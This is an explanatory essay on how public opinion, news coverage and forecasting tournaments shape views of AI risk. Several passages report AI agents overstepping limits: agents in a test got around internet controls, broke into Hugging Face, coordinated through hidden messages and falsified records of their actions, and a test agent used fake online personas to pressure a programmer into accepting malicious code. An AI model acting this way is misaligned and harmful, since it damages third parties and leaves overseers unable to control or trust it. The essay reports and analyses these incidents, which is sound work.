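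METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by the time a skilled person would need to do it. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task that it completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, two models that Anthropic released nine months apart. METR later put the horizon for Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

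This doesn't mean that Mythos Preview can replace a programmer for two days. Few employers would keep a programmer who failed at half her assignments, and real work is usually messier than a test with a clear goal. The figures are also uncertain. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, lowering the values for recent models by up to 20%, and it says its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

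All three tests mostly use problems with a clear right answer, so they mostly measure the kind of progress that Karpathy's second group sees. Other people have noticed less progress. In Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*, a poll of 1,004 registered voters that ended on 2 March 2026, 53% said AI was not very or not at all useful in their daily lives, and 12% found it very useful.

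But nearly nine in ten of the same voters expected AI to change the way we live, and 53% expected a lot of change. Many people must therefore find today's AI unhelpful and still expect it to matter. Karpathy's account explains why someone who has used only weak models would be unimpressed by AI now, but many such people evidently don't assume it will stay unimpressive.

### Straight lines and doublings

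Even people who know that AI is improving may misjudge where it will be in a few years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can do, doubles roughly every four months. Suppose AI can do one-hour tasks in January and two-hour tasks in May. Someone who extends this in a straight line adds an hour every four months. For September she predicts three hours and the doubling gives four, close enough that her method seems to work. But she predicts seven hours after two years and 10 after three, while the doubling gives 64 and 512.

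Old impressions of AI are misleading for the same reason. If the horizon doubles every four months, someone who last tried AI a year ago is judging AI by a system with an eighth of the current horizon.

Psychologists call the tendency to underestimate this kind of growth exponential growth bias. In the best-known experiment on it, by Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria (1975), 90% of the participants gave estimates below half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave estimates below a tenth of it, according to Teichman and Zamir (2022). A later critic argued that the experiment's design had serious flaws, so the case for the bias shouldn't rest on it alone. But Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, also found gross underestimates, whether people saw the growth as numbers or as a graph. A further experiment, *Extrapolation of exponential time series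 is not enhanced by having more data*, found that people extrapolated no better when they were given more data. Another year of rising AI test scores may therefore not settle the disagreement.

More recent evidence comes from *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021). In March 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, Schonger and Sele asked 227 students at Swiss universities to imagine a country with 974 infections and estimate the number after 30 days, without a calculator. The correct answer was about a million. One group was told that infections grew by 26% a day, and its median guess was 15,000. The other was told the equivalent, that infections doubled every three days, and its median guess was 256,000. Most students in both groups knew that people tend to underestimate such growth, since more than 80% expected the other participants to guess too low. When infections doubled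 every eight days instead, the median guess of the group that saw doubling times was slightly too high.

The bias can affect what people want governments to do. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) told Americans that infections were doubling every three days and asked them to estimate the number about two weeks later. Some participants had to estimate it in three-day steps. Their final estimates were 173% higher than those of participants who made a single guess, and they were more willing to support social distancing and a lockdown.

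A similar exercise might make people take AI more seriously. But the Swiss students only had to calculate what would happen if growth continued, whereas people who argue about AI disagree over whether its growth will continue. Epidemics slow down when the virus runs out of people to infect, and AI progress could slow down when developers run short of chips, electricity or money. A sceptic who expects such a slowdown isn't making the students' mistake. Some forecasters have underestimated recent progress, as people with this bias would, but they may have had other reasons for caution.

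### Whether people who use AI more worry more

Most surveys find that heavy users of AI are less worried than other people, at least about AI in general. We would expect the opposite if experience of powerful AI made people afraid.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has some of the most detailed figures. It surveyed 1,320 American adults in June and July 2026 and grouped them by how often they had used AI in the past month. Heavy users had used it many times or almost every day, and light users had used it less often.

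| Answer | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the US over ten years will be negative | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Its effect on education will be negative | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Its effect on jobs will be negative | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Its effect on privacy will be negative | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 70% | 63% |

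Heavy users are much more hopeful than other people about AI as a whole but just as gloomy about jobs and privacy. They seem to see more benefits without seeing fewer of these particular harms. The gap in overall hopefulness between heavy users and non-users was only 12 points in the spring, compared with 25 in the summer, but the later survey included just 253 non-users, so their figure could easily be off by eight points.

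Other surveys also find that users are more positive. When an Ipsos poll for Google made people choose whether they were more excited or more concerned, 14% of those who use AI "a lot" chose concerned, compared with 71% of those who don't use it. Google sells AI, so it had a reason to publicise that result. But *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) found the same pattern, with mostly negative opinions among non-users and overwhelmingly positive ones among both casual and proficient users.

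Gallup and Microsoft surveyed people in 37 countries and found that frequent users of AI tended to trust it more and worry about it less. Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, told Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, that nobody knows which way the relationship runs. Using AI may reassure people, or people who already trust it may be more willing to use it. Comparing countries makes the relationship more confusing, because the US was one of only three in which negative feelings about AI outweighed positive ones.

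Olson (2026), in *The people who use AI the most are also the most worried about it*, seems to find the opposite of what these polls found. He notes that Americans under 30 are among the heaviest users and that 48% of them say AI will harm society, a higher share than in any other age group. But we can learn little about individuals by comparing age groups. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found both patterns in a single survey. Adults under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to be heavy users and to expect a negative effect on the country, even though heavy users as a whole were the least likely to expect one. Young people must have some other reason for their pessimism. They may be worried about work, since 69% of them expected AI to be bad for jobs, compared with 50% of those aged 65 and over.

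The data on catastrophe itself are thin. The Annenberg survey didn't cover it. Fox News found that 52% of voters were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, but the results published by group give conflicting hints about whether this concern is related to using AI. Voters in households with incomes below $50,000 were unusually likely both to find AI useless and to fear losing control to it. Republicans were also more worried than average, but younger Republicans were among those who found AI most useful.

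How often people use AI is also a poor guide to what they have seen it do. Gallup found that even "daily" was too broad a category, because people who use AI once a day feel very differently about it from those who use it many times a day. To test Karpathy's account, a pollster would have to ask people which system they use, what they use it for, and how likely they think a catastrophe is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that AI experts who know the main ideas of AI safety are more worried, but knowing those ideas is different from using AI.

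### What insiders see, and whom they meet

Employees of AI companies have the most experience with AI. As Axios points out, they use unreleased models weeks before the public does and see early results from future models months ahead, so their warnings may concern progress that nobody outside the companies can see yet.

But people who work at AI companies are also an unusual group, because someone who thinks that language models are a dead end is unlikely to apply for a job at Anthropic. Imagine 1,000 engineers, of whom 100 believe that AI will soon transform the world. If half of the believers join an AI company and only one in twenty of the others do, the company hires 50 believers and 45 others. Most of its staff would then have believed in transformative AI before they saw any unreleased models.

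Insiders' social lives may strengthen the belief. According to Axios, they spend their nights and weekends discussing with other enthusiasts whether AI will cure cancer or destroy humanity. Understanding AI describes a conference in Berkeley where many attendees were "AGI-pilled", or convinced that AGI is close. Karpathy joked that the professional users he described suffer most from "AI psychosis".

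People who changed their minds are better evidence that experience shapes opinion, because selection can't so easily explain a change. In October 2025, for example, Karpathy said that agents couldn't reason well enough and struggled to use tools correctly, according to Roytburg (2025). Six months later he called their recent progress in technical work staggering. He was an expert both times, so the agents had most likely improved. But he is only one person, and he changed his mind about what AI can do, not about how dangerous it is.

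### From test scores to the economy

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, and Gary Marcus both doubt that higher test scores mean equally large changes in the world. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), Naam interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, although scores elsewhere were rising steeply. In September, Marcus disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI.

Some evidence supports their view even in programming, where AI is strongest. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Writing code is only part of making software. Somebody still has to decide what to build and check that it works, and people have to want the finished product.

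This is a strong objection to the idea that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, since AI research has slow steps too. It is a weaker objection to fears of misuse or of agents that escape control. A new product needs customers before it changes the economy, but agents can do harm without anyone adopting them, as they did when they broke into Hugging Face.

### Impressed but unworried

Someone who becomes convinced that AI is powerful may simply become an enthusiast. Most of the heavy users in Google's poll were excited, and Emil Michael wants powerful AI for the Pentagon. Karpathy described the problems with agents as difficult but "surmountable". He doesn't deny that AI could help to improve AI, but according to Understanding AI, he sees this as continuing a process that began decades ago, when programmers first wrote tools that made programming faster.

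A week with Claude Code might therefore change one sceptic's view of the risk a lot and another's very little. Bob, in the earlier example, gave only a 10% chance that AI would become far more capable, but agreed with Alice about the rest. If the week raised his 10% to 80%, his estimate of catastrophe would rise from 1.5% to 12%, the same as hers. Carol also starts at 10%, but she thinks there is only a 1% chance that people would lose control of such a system or use it to do great harm, and a 30% chance that this would grow into a catastrophe. The same change would raise her estimate from 0.03% to 0.24%.

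## How news coverage selects and frames AI risk

Almost everyone who knows that OpenAI's agents broke into a company's computers in July 2026 learned it from the news. Journalists decided that the break-in was worth reporting and chose whom to ask about it, what to present it as an example of, and what to put in the headline. Other people then repeated the story. A researcher's warning becomes news in the same way, and each step can make the danger look larger or smaller.

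### From an event to a story

Journalists can report only what they hear about. In May 2026, two months before the break-in, OpenAI's agents were already leaving each other messages on a service meant for installing software, and some had reached the internet without permission. OpenAI described this in a technical report on 26 August. Reporters had little chance of covering it in the spring, because even the OpenAI leaders responsible for handling such incidents didn't know about the message board in early July. Good behaviour also gets little coverage because it makes dull headlines, even when it is relevant to the danger, as with OpenAI's finding that its ordinary coding agents had caused no serious incidents.

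What journalists choose to cover can affect what the public thinks is important. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw called this agenda-setting in 1972. They had interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign, and the issues the voters considered important closely matched those that got the most coverage. The voters didn't necessarily share the journalists' opinions on those issues. The match also couldn't show whether coverage shaped voters' priorities or followed them, because editors try to cover what their readers already care about.

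News sites published much more about AI after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles that 18 popular, free, English-language news sites published from six months before the launch to six months after it. The average rose from 132 articles a month to 842, a little more than sixfold, though the paper's abstract calls the rise tenfold.

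Reporters tend to quote the same people. Ryazanov and colleagues describe an earlier study of American and British coverage, which found that the ten most cited AI scholars got 70% of the attention and that journalists favoured experts from industry over academics. In their own data, company heads and political leaders became more prominent after ChatGPT's release. A reader who concludes that "the experts" are worried, or that only companies are, may be judging from the few people reporters quote most often.

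The frame of a story tells readers what it is about. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) studied how people frame AI. They analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024 and interviewed 57 people who work with AI, some in 2021 and the rest in 2023. They found three recurring debates: whether engineers design an AI's abilities or the abilities emerge as systems grow, whether AI is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to speed up or slow down its development. Interviewees also used frames to decide who was responsible for what AI does. So two reporters can describe the same break-in accurately, one as the work of a dangerous new kind of mind and the other as the work of a careless company.

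Headlines rarely have room for detail, yet they spread further than the rest of the story. Some headlines about Politico's September poll, for example, made Americans sound more frightened or more certain than their answers did. Repeating stories is also getting easier, because software that can break news can also rewrite other outlets' stories. According to Gizmodo's *An AI-Powered News Site Scooped Human Journalists. Now What?*, an AI-driven site called RuntimeWire published a major scoop about the July break-in well before human reporters did.

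In 1988 the geographer Roger Kasperson and his colleagues proposed the idea of the social amplification of risk to explain why some hazards alarm the public even though experts consider them minor, while some serious ones hardly bother anyone. They argued that journalists, officials, scientists and campaigners can make a risk seem bigger or smaller as they pass on information about it. The public's reaction then has effects of its own, such as new laws or lost trust, which may reach far beyond the people the original event harmed.

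Kasperson's theory fits the July break-in quite well. The damage known at the time was limited to some credentials and internal data, but a Texas congressman called for mandatory independent safety tests, and Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to share open security tools. This response wasn't necessarily an overreaction, because a small accident can be good evidence of a large one to come. The theory is hard to apply to such cases because saying that journalists amplified a risk requires knowing how big it was to begin with. Physicists can measure a radiation leak, but there is no agreed estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, so people who say that the press amplifies this risk have usually decided already that the chance is small.

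### What researchers found by counting articles

Ryazanov and colleagues also checked whether worry about AI became more common in the coverage. They used software to label the situations described in sentences about AI, such as someone giving a warning or something being at risk. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% before ChatGPT's release to 44.8% after it.

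That rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because the average article also mentioned AI a third more often after the launch, which gave it more chances to mention danger. A better measure is the share of danger-related labels among all labels, which rose by about a quarter, from 1.76% to 2.19%.

The clearest change was in how often AI was portrayed as the source of the danger. Two people read 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from each period, and found that AI was the source in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two-thirds of the later ones. In the rest, it was portrayed as harmless, helpful or having benefits that balanced the risk. Much of the increase came from mentions of particular abuses, such as fraud, but vague references to "AI risks" also roughly doubled. The researchers don't claim that ChatGPT caused any of this. Their second period included the spring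 of 2023, when well-known researchers publicly called for a pause in AI development, and reporters would have covered that anyway.

Extinction has been a small part of the coverage. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) gathered 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to select the 16,312 articles that it classified as reporting a negative impact, and to sort those impacts into categories.

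| Kind of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Harmful content | 8.3% |
| Existential, including loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

About 1,180 articles mentioned existential risks, less than 3% of the articles about AI. Extinction clearly hadn't taken over the news by late 2024, though people who call it a distraction from present harms often talk as if it had. These figures are approximate, because the model put about 15% of a test sample into a plainly wrong category, and paywalls and missing pages kept most of the articles out of the study. The method also gives a front-page story the same weight as a short item on page 20. The data end long before the hacks and warnings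 of 2026, which may have changed the coverage a great deal.

Allaham and colleagues found that right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks in 9.1% of articles, compared with 6.8% for left-leaning outlets. This seems to count against the idea that Americans simply absorb their side's coverage, since liberals are now more worried than conservatives. But the outlets came from many countries, and in 2023 American conservatives were slightly more worried than liberals.

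Coverage also differs by region. For *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) collected 8,924 articles about AI and 4,000 on other subjects, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They asked two language models to state the moral of each story. North American articles about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely than the others to have a cautionary moral.

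North American news is negative about other subjects too, though. Piper and Pearman estimated that 33% of its articles about AI were negative, compared with 41% of its other articles. When they controlled for how negative each article was, the gap in cautionary morals fell from 15.1 points to 5.0.

The second figure may be too low. An article that warns about AI is negative partly because of the warning, so removing the effect of negativity also removes some of the caution the study was meant to measure. The comparison with other subjects is stronger evidence that American journalists are critical of most things they cover. The study also includes only 12 outlets, which makes its results hard to generalise, and an English-language newspaper published in China may be a poor guide to what most Chinese readers see. Still, an American who judges world opinion by American newspapers probably overestimates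 how worried people in other countries are.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

News coverage of the July incident can be checked against two detailed reports that came out afterwards. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment designed to keep them off the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July. For the next few weeks, reporters relied mostly on what the two companies had chosen to disclose.

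Some headlines described the Hugging Face breach plainly, such as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Others used the word "rogue". Henrys, in *Advanced AI models went rogue and hacked startup in 'unprecedented incident'*, also wrote that the agent had escaped containment. Cameron (2026), in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, wrote that it "ran amok" and "freed itself from confinement". Even careful articles had "rogue" in their headlines. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*, explained that the models had been pursuing the goal OpenAI set them, and quoted Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University, who saw no sign that they had schemed or tried to mislead anyone.

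Experts disagreed over whether to call OpenAI's agent "rogue". In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, the security researcher Alan Woodward rejected the word because the agent had done what OpenAI asked, by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the word was fair if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended. He pointed out that hacking another company was never an acceptable way to do the task.

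Several critics thought the word "rogue" served OpenAI's interests. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, called it a convenient way for the company to escape responsibility while making its models look powerful. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, said the word was used to shift blame for a botched experiment onto the model. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* quotes a similar objection from Hannes Cools, who has studied how newspapers swing between portraying AI as a helping hand and as Frankenstein's monster. He said people had decided to switch the safeguards off.

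They have a point about responsibility, but the word "rogue" may have come from journalists. Henrys's headline attributed "went rogue" to OpenAI, but her quotes from the company don't include the phrase. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI called the models "hyperfocused" on the test. That description also focuses attention on the models rather than the people who set up the experiment, but it hardly suggests a rebellion.

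On 26 August, OpenAI published its technical report, and METR, which measures AI's time horizons, published the results of an independent investigation. The table compares the early descriptions with both sets of findings.

| Early description | Where it appeared | What the August reports found |
|---|---|---|
| The AI "went rogue" | Henrys, Cameron, Nolan | Agents went far beyond their task, but in an effort to pass the test |
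| It escaped | Henrys, Cameron | Agents got around controls meant to keep them off the internet |
| A single agent did it | Cameron | About 700 agents took part |
| It wanted to steal the answers | NPR, Scientific American | The main aim seems to have been to learn how the scoring worked |
| It "didn't know it was hacking" | Fortune | Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task |
| There was no sign of scheming | An expert in Nolan's article | Agents looked for ways to alter the records of what they had done |

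"Escaped" was accurate if it meant getting onto the internet, though some readers may have imagined a model copying itself to a computer beyond OpenAI's control. "Rogue" misled anyone who took it to mean that the AI had turned against its makers. The reassuring details, however, were more misleading than the alarming ones. When Fortune (2026) explained on 29 July that the AI was just completing a task, readers could reasonably have pictured one confused program. But according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 7% of the records it examined had been falsified in places, though only on a small scale.

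METR's account has limits too. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says nothing important was removed without disclosure. When METR says that agents "recognised" something, it relies on their written reasoning, which may not fully explain their actions.

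The new evidence didn't settle the argument over frames. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concentrated on the company's failures. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), published the same day, kept "rogue" in the headline. The facts support both frames. OpenAI was careless, because its staff had traced suspicious activity to one of these tests on 27 June and decided they didn't need to stop it. The agents also did things nobody had asked for. Readers who see only the first story will probably want inspections and penalties, while those who see only the second may want more research on controlling AI.

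Two columnists thought the language used to describe AI was doing harm. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, criticised the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel for describing the agents as a civilisation and a conspiracy, which she thought drew attention away from human failures. Ahmed (2026), in *‘Going rogue’*, quoted the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who said that in one incident Anthropic's models "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". Seth's correction is useful in some cases, but it doesn't fit a British government test that Ahmed also describes, in which an agent created fake people online to pressure a programmer into accepting malicious code. The testers said it had done so without specific prompting.

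### The "10%" claim

Hubinger's estimate in September was harder to report well, because no investigation could check it. CBS News ran the headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, which attributed the number to him and didn't call it a finding. But many readers will assume that a researcher's number comes from research, and this one was a personal judgement. The headline also left out his ten-year time limit.

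Big Technology and Talking Points Memo questioned where such numbers come from, but in separate articles, so plenty of people must have seen the number without seeing its source questioned.

Several reports used Emil Michael of the Pentagon as the opposing voice. His phrase "doom loop" was quotable, and he had an obvious interest in the matter, but neither the phrase nor his faith in markets and cooperation helps a reader judge whether 10% is too high. Gary Marcus or Cal Newport would have been a better choice, because they dispute particular steps in the argument. Reporters could also have asked both Hubinger and Michael what they would expect to see in the next two years if they were wrong.

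The estimate then changed as people repeated it. Altman said a 10% chance of AI killing everybody by the end of the decade was unacceptable, combining Hubinger's number with Coxon's nearer deadline. If the risk were the same every year, this change would more than double the annual risk.

### Too much alarm or too much doubt

Newport thinks the press made the July incident sound much scarier than it was. He collected examples, including an Associated Press joke that the director of *The Terminator* had warned us, and replied that a sloppy company had been running software designed to hack and no agent had gone rogue. OpenAI's report later confirmed the sloppiness. But he wrote before METR described hundreds of agents working together on an attack they recognised as out of bounds, and his view that there was "nothing fundamentally surprising" about the incident is now hard to defend.

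A stronger form of his complaint is that journalists spread alarm on behalf of AI companies. Company leaders feature prominently in the coverage, which gives this claim some support. The break-in is a poor example of it, because the victim, Hugging Face, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent five days before anyone knew that the agent belonged to OpenAI.

Groups other than AI companies also influence the coverage. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reported that OpenAI had complained to NBC News because a reporter who wrote about OpenAI's legal threats was on a fellowship funded by the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. OpenAI objected to the funding, not the reporting.

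Casey Newton makes the opposite complaint in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. He was astonished by how many educated people dismissed the July attack as marketing or said that a system without intentions was nothing to worry about. He replies to the first group that OpenAI lost control of its models, failed to notice for days and the police became involved. To the second, he says that a company whose data is being stolen won't much care whether the thief is sentient. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. His examples come mainly from replies on the social network Bluesky, so they show that many people dismiss the danger, but not that newspapers encourage them to.

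Newspapers can encourage disagreement through false balance, giving two sides equal weight when the evidence strongly favours one. The best-known case is climate change. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff studied coverage from 1988 to 2002 in four leading American newspapers. They found that about half of the articles they sampled gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes of warming, although scientists overwhelmingly agreed that humans were contributing.

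Informed people disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction, so quoting both Hubinger and a sceptic is accurate reporting. But OpenAI's agents did break into Hugging Face, and an article that gave equal space to the theory that it was a stunt would mislead its readers. A reporter can state the break-in as fact and present extinction as disputed in the same article. She goes wrong if she writes as though the hack proved that AI will cause extinction, or as though doubts about extinction were a reason to think the hack was made up.

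### Effects on readers

Content studies show what journalists published, but not who read it, who believed it or who was already worried. Finding that out takes experiments in which different people read different versions of a story.

Opinion trends give a few hints about how coverage affects the public. In Pew's surveys, Americans' unease about AI rose in the months after ChatGPT's launch, as coverage grew and became more worried in tone. But millions of people were also trying ChatGPT in those months, which may have contributed to the rise. The unease then levelled off, and the many news stories about "rogue" AI in the summer of 2026 did little to change what people expected of AI in their daily lives.

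Very few voters put AI among their top issues in The Argument's poll, even after more than three years of heavy coverage. According to agenda-setting theory, heavy coverage makes an issue seem important, so AI should have become a higher priority for the public. Much of the coverage was about products and share prices, which may be why it didn't make AI a political concern. The poll also came before the July break-in, so repeating it now would be a better test of the theory.

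Comparing countries also doesn't show whether news coverage shapes public opinion about AI or follows it. The United States has unusually cautionary news about AI and, according to Gallup, unusually negative public attitudes toward it. The coverage may make readers more negative, but American editors who think their readers distrust AI also have a good commercial reason to publish stories that agree with them.

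## Whose forecasts deserve belief

Readers of a news report that quotes both Hubinger and a sceptic have to choose between them, but few can check the reasoning of either. They can instead ask what kind of person usually gets such things right. Hubinger knows the subject because he works on alignment every day. Other people know much less about AI, but they have made forecasts about many kinds of events, and someone has counted how often they were right.

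The psychologist Philip Tetlock argued for judging forecasters by their measured records. In forecasting contests on world politics, he found some generalists who consistently did better than the other contestants, and he called them superforecasters. But their record mostly covers events less than two years away. In one comparison of superforecasters with other contestants, the average question stayed open for 214 days, whereas a forecast about 2100 has to look more than a hundred times as far ahead.

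Experts also have weaknesses as forecasters. An AI researcher may understand how a model learns, but the chance of extinction also depends on how governments react and how hard it is to kill everyone, and she may know little about either. Usually nobody has scored her earlier forecasts. She may also have entered her field because she already thought AI was dangerous.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

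In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned that forecasting tournaments are badly suited to this subject because the stakes are extreme, forecasters wait a very long time to learn whether they were right, and early events that indicate the long-run outcome are hard to find. Three months later, Karger and Tetlock helped run such a tournament.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting and how to improve it, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They answered questions about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. Some of the answers would be known by 2024, and others not until 2100.

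The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) couldn't reward people in 2022 for being right about 2100, so it rewarded things it could judge sooner. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that FRI tried out bonuses for people who both gave persuasive reasons and accurately predicted the other participants' forecasts. If each side knew something the other didn't, months of argument with money at stake should have brought them closer together.

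The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For the wider category of catastrophes caused by AI, their figures were 12% and 2.13%.

The superforecasters still thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. They put extinction from nuclear war at 0.074%, while the experts on nuclear weapons put it at 0.55%, according to figures that readers of FRI's announcement took from the full results. So for both dangers, the experts' estimates were seven or eight times as high as the superforecasters'. The gap on AI is much wider in percentage points mainly because both groups thought AI was the bigger threat. FRI also found that people who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons. Part of the disagreement about AI may therefore come from how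 dangerous people think the world is in general.

Few participants in either group changed their minds. One possible reason is that about half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Participants later complained that they had argued through written comments and often waited more than a week for a reply. One said he had forgotten what he had been thinking by the time a reply came.

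Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people may look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when they won't be proved wrong in time to be embarrassed. As evidence, they report that the participants most worried about AI gave unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else would be. But the same pattern would appear if the worried people were right, since someone who expects AI to become dangerous in the 2040s has no reason to make extreme forecasts about 2024.

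FRI also found that the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. This supports the sceptics only weakly, because people tend to assume that others think as they do. Participants whose views were close to the middle of the group would therefore have predicted the group's forecasts best, whatever the actual risk from AI.

The 3% also comes from experts who chose to enter a tournament, not from a survey of AI researchers. About 42% of these experts had attended an effective altruist meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and takes existential risk very seriously. The experts also had to be willing to spend months debating existential risk with strangers, and such people may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

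### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

Some readers thought the tournament had failed to change minds because the two sides hadn't really engaged with each other. The superforecasters might never have understood the case for AI risk, or the experts might have spent too little time with intelligent sceptics. FRI tested this explanation in April and May 2023 with a smaller group that had more time and help.

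For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues picked 22 people because they disagreed strongly. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the organisers expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended some of them. Because the organisers chose people from both ends of the range of opinion, the results can't show how common either view is.

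Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, who thinks AI could make this the most important century in history, and questioned experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they had to summarise each other's views.

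At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse so deep that the human population would stay tiny or extremely poor for a million years. At the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. The most worried sceptic finished at 2% and the least worried member of the other group at 2.4%, so the groups still didn't overlap.

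Even this small change wasn't all due to the debate. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of those six said that politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. The two months of discussion coincided with unusually dramatic news about AI, which seems to have changed estimates at least as much as the discussion did.

Misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked each group for the other side's best arguments, the answers closely matched what the other side had said. The sceptics knew that the concerned group thought alignment was hard and companies had reasons to be careless, and the concerned group knew that the sceptics thought many things would have to go wrong and that killing everyone is difficult. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that a person can summarise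 an argument without fully appreciating its strength, and two months may have been too short for that. Still, 80 hours wasn't enough to change either side's mind, which weakens the view that people disagree only because they haven't heard the other side's arguments.

### Which discoveries would narrow the gap

The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and ought to change people's estimates for 2100. They and the organisers suggested about 250, and everyone then made forecasts on the most promising ones. For each question, they estimated how likely a "yes" was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be after a "yes". The table shows the medians for seven of the questions. Before hearing any answers, the concerned group put the risk of catastrophe at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%.

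| Event by 2030 | Chance of it: concerned | Chance of it: sceptics | Risk by 2100 if it happens: concerned | Risk by 2100 if it happens: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
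| The median superforecaster gives at least a 5% chance of extinction from AI | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 10% | 25% | 0.1% |

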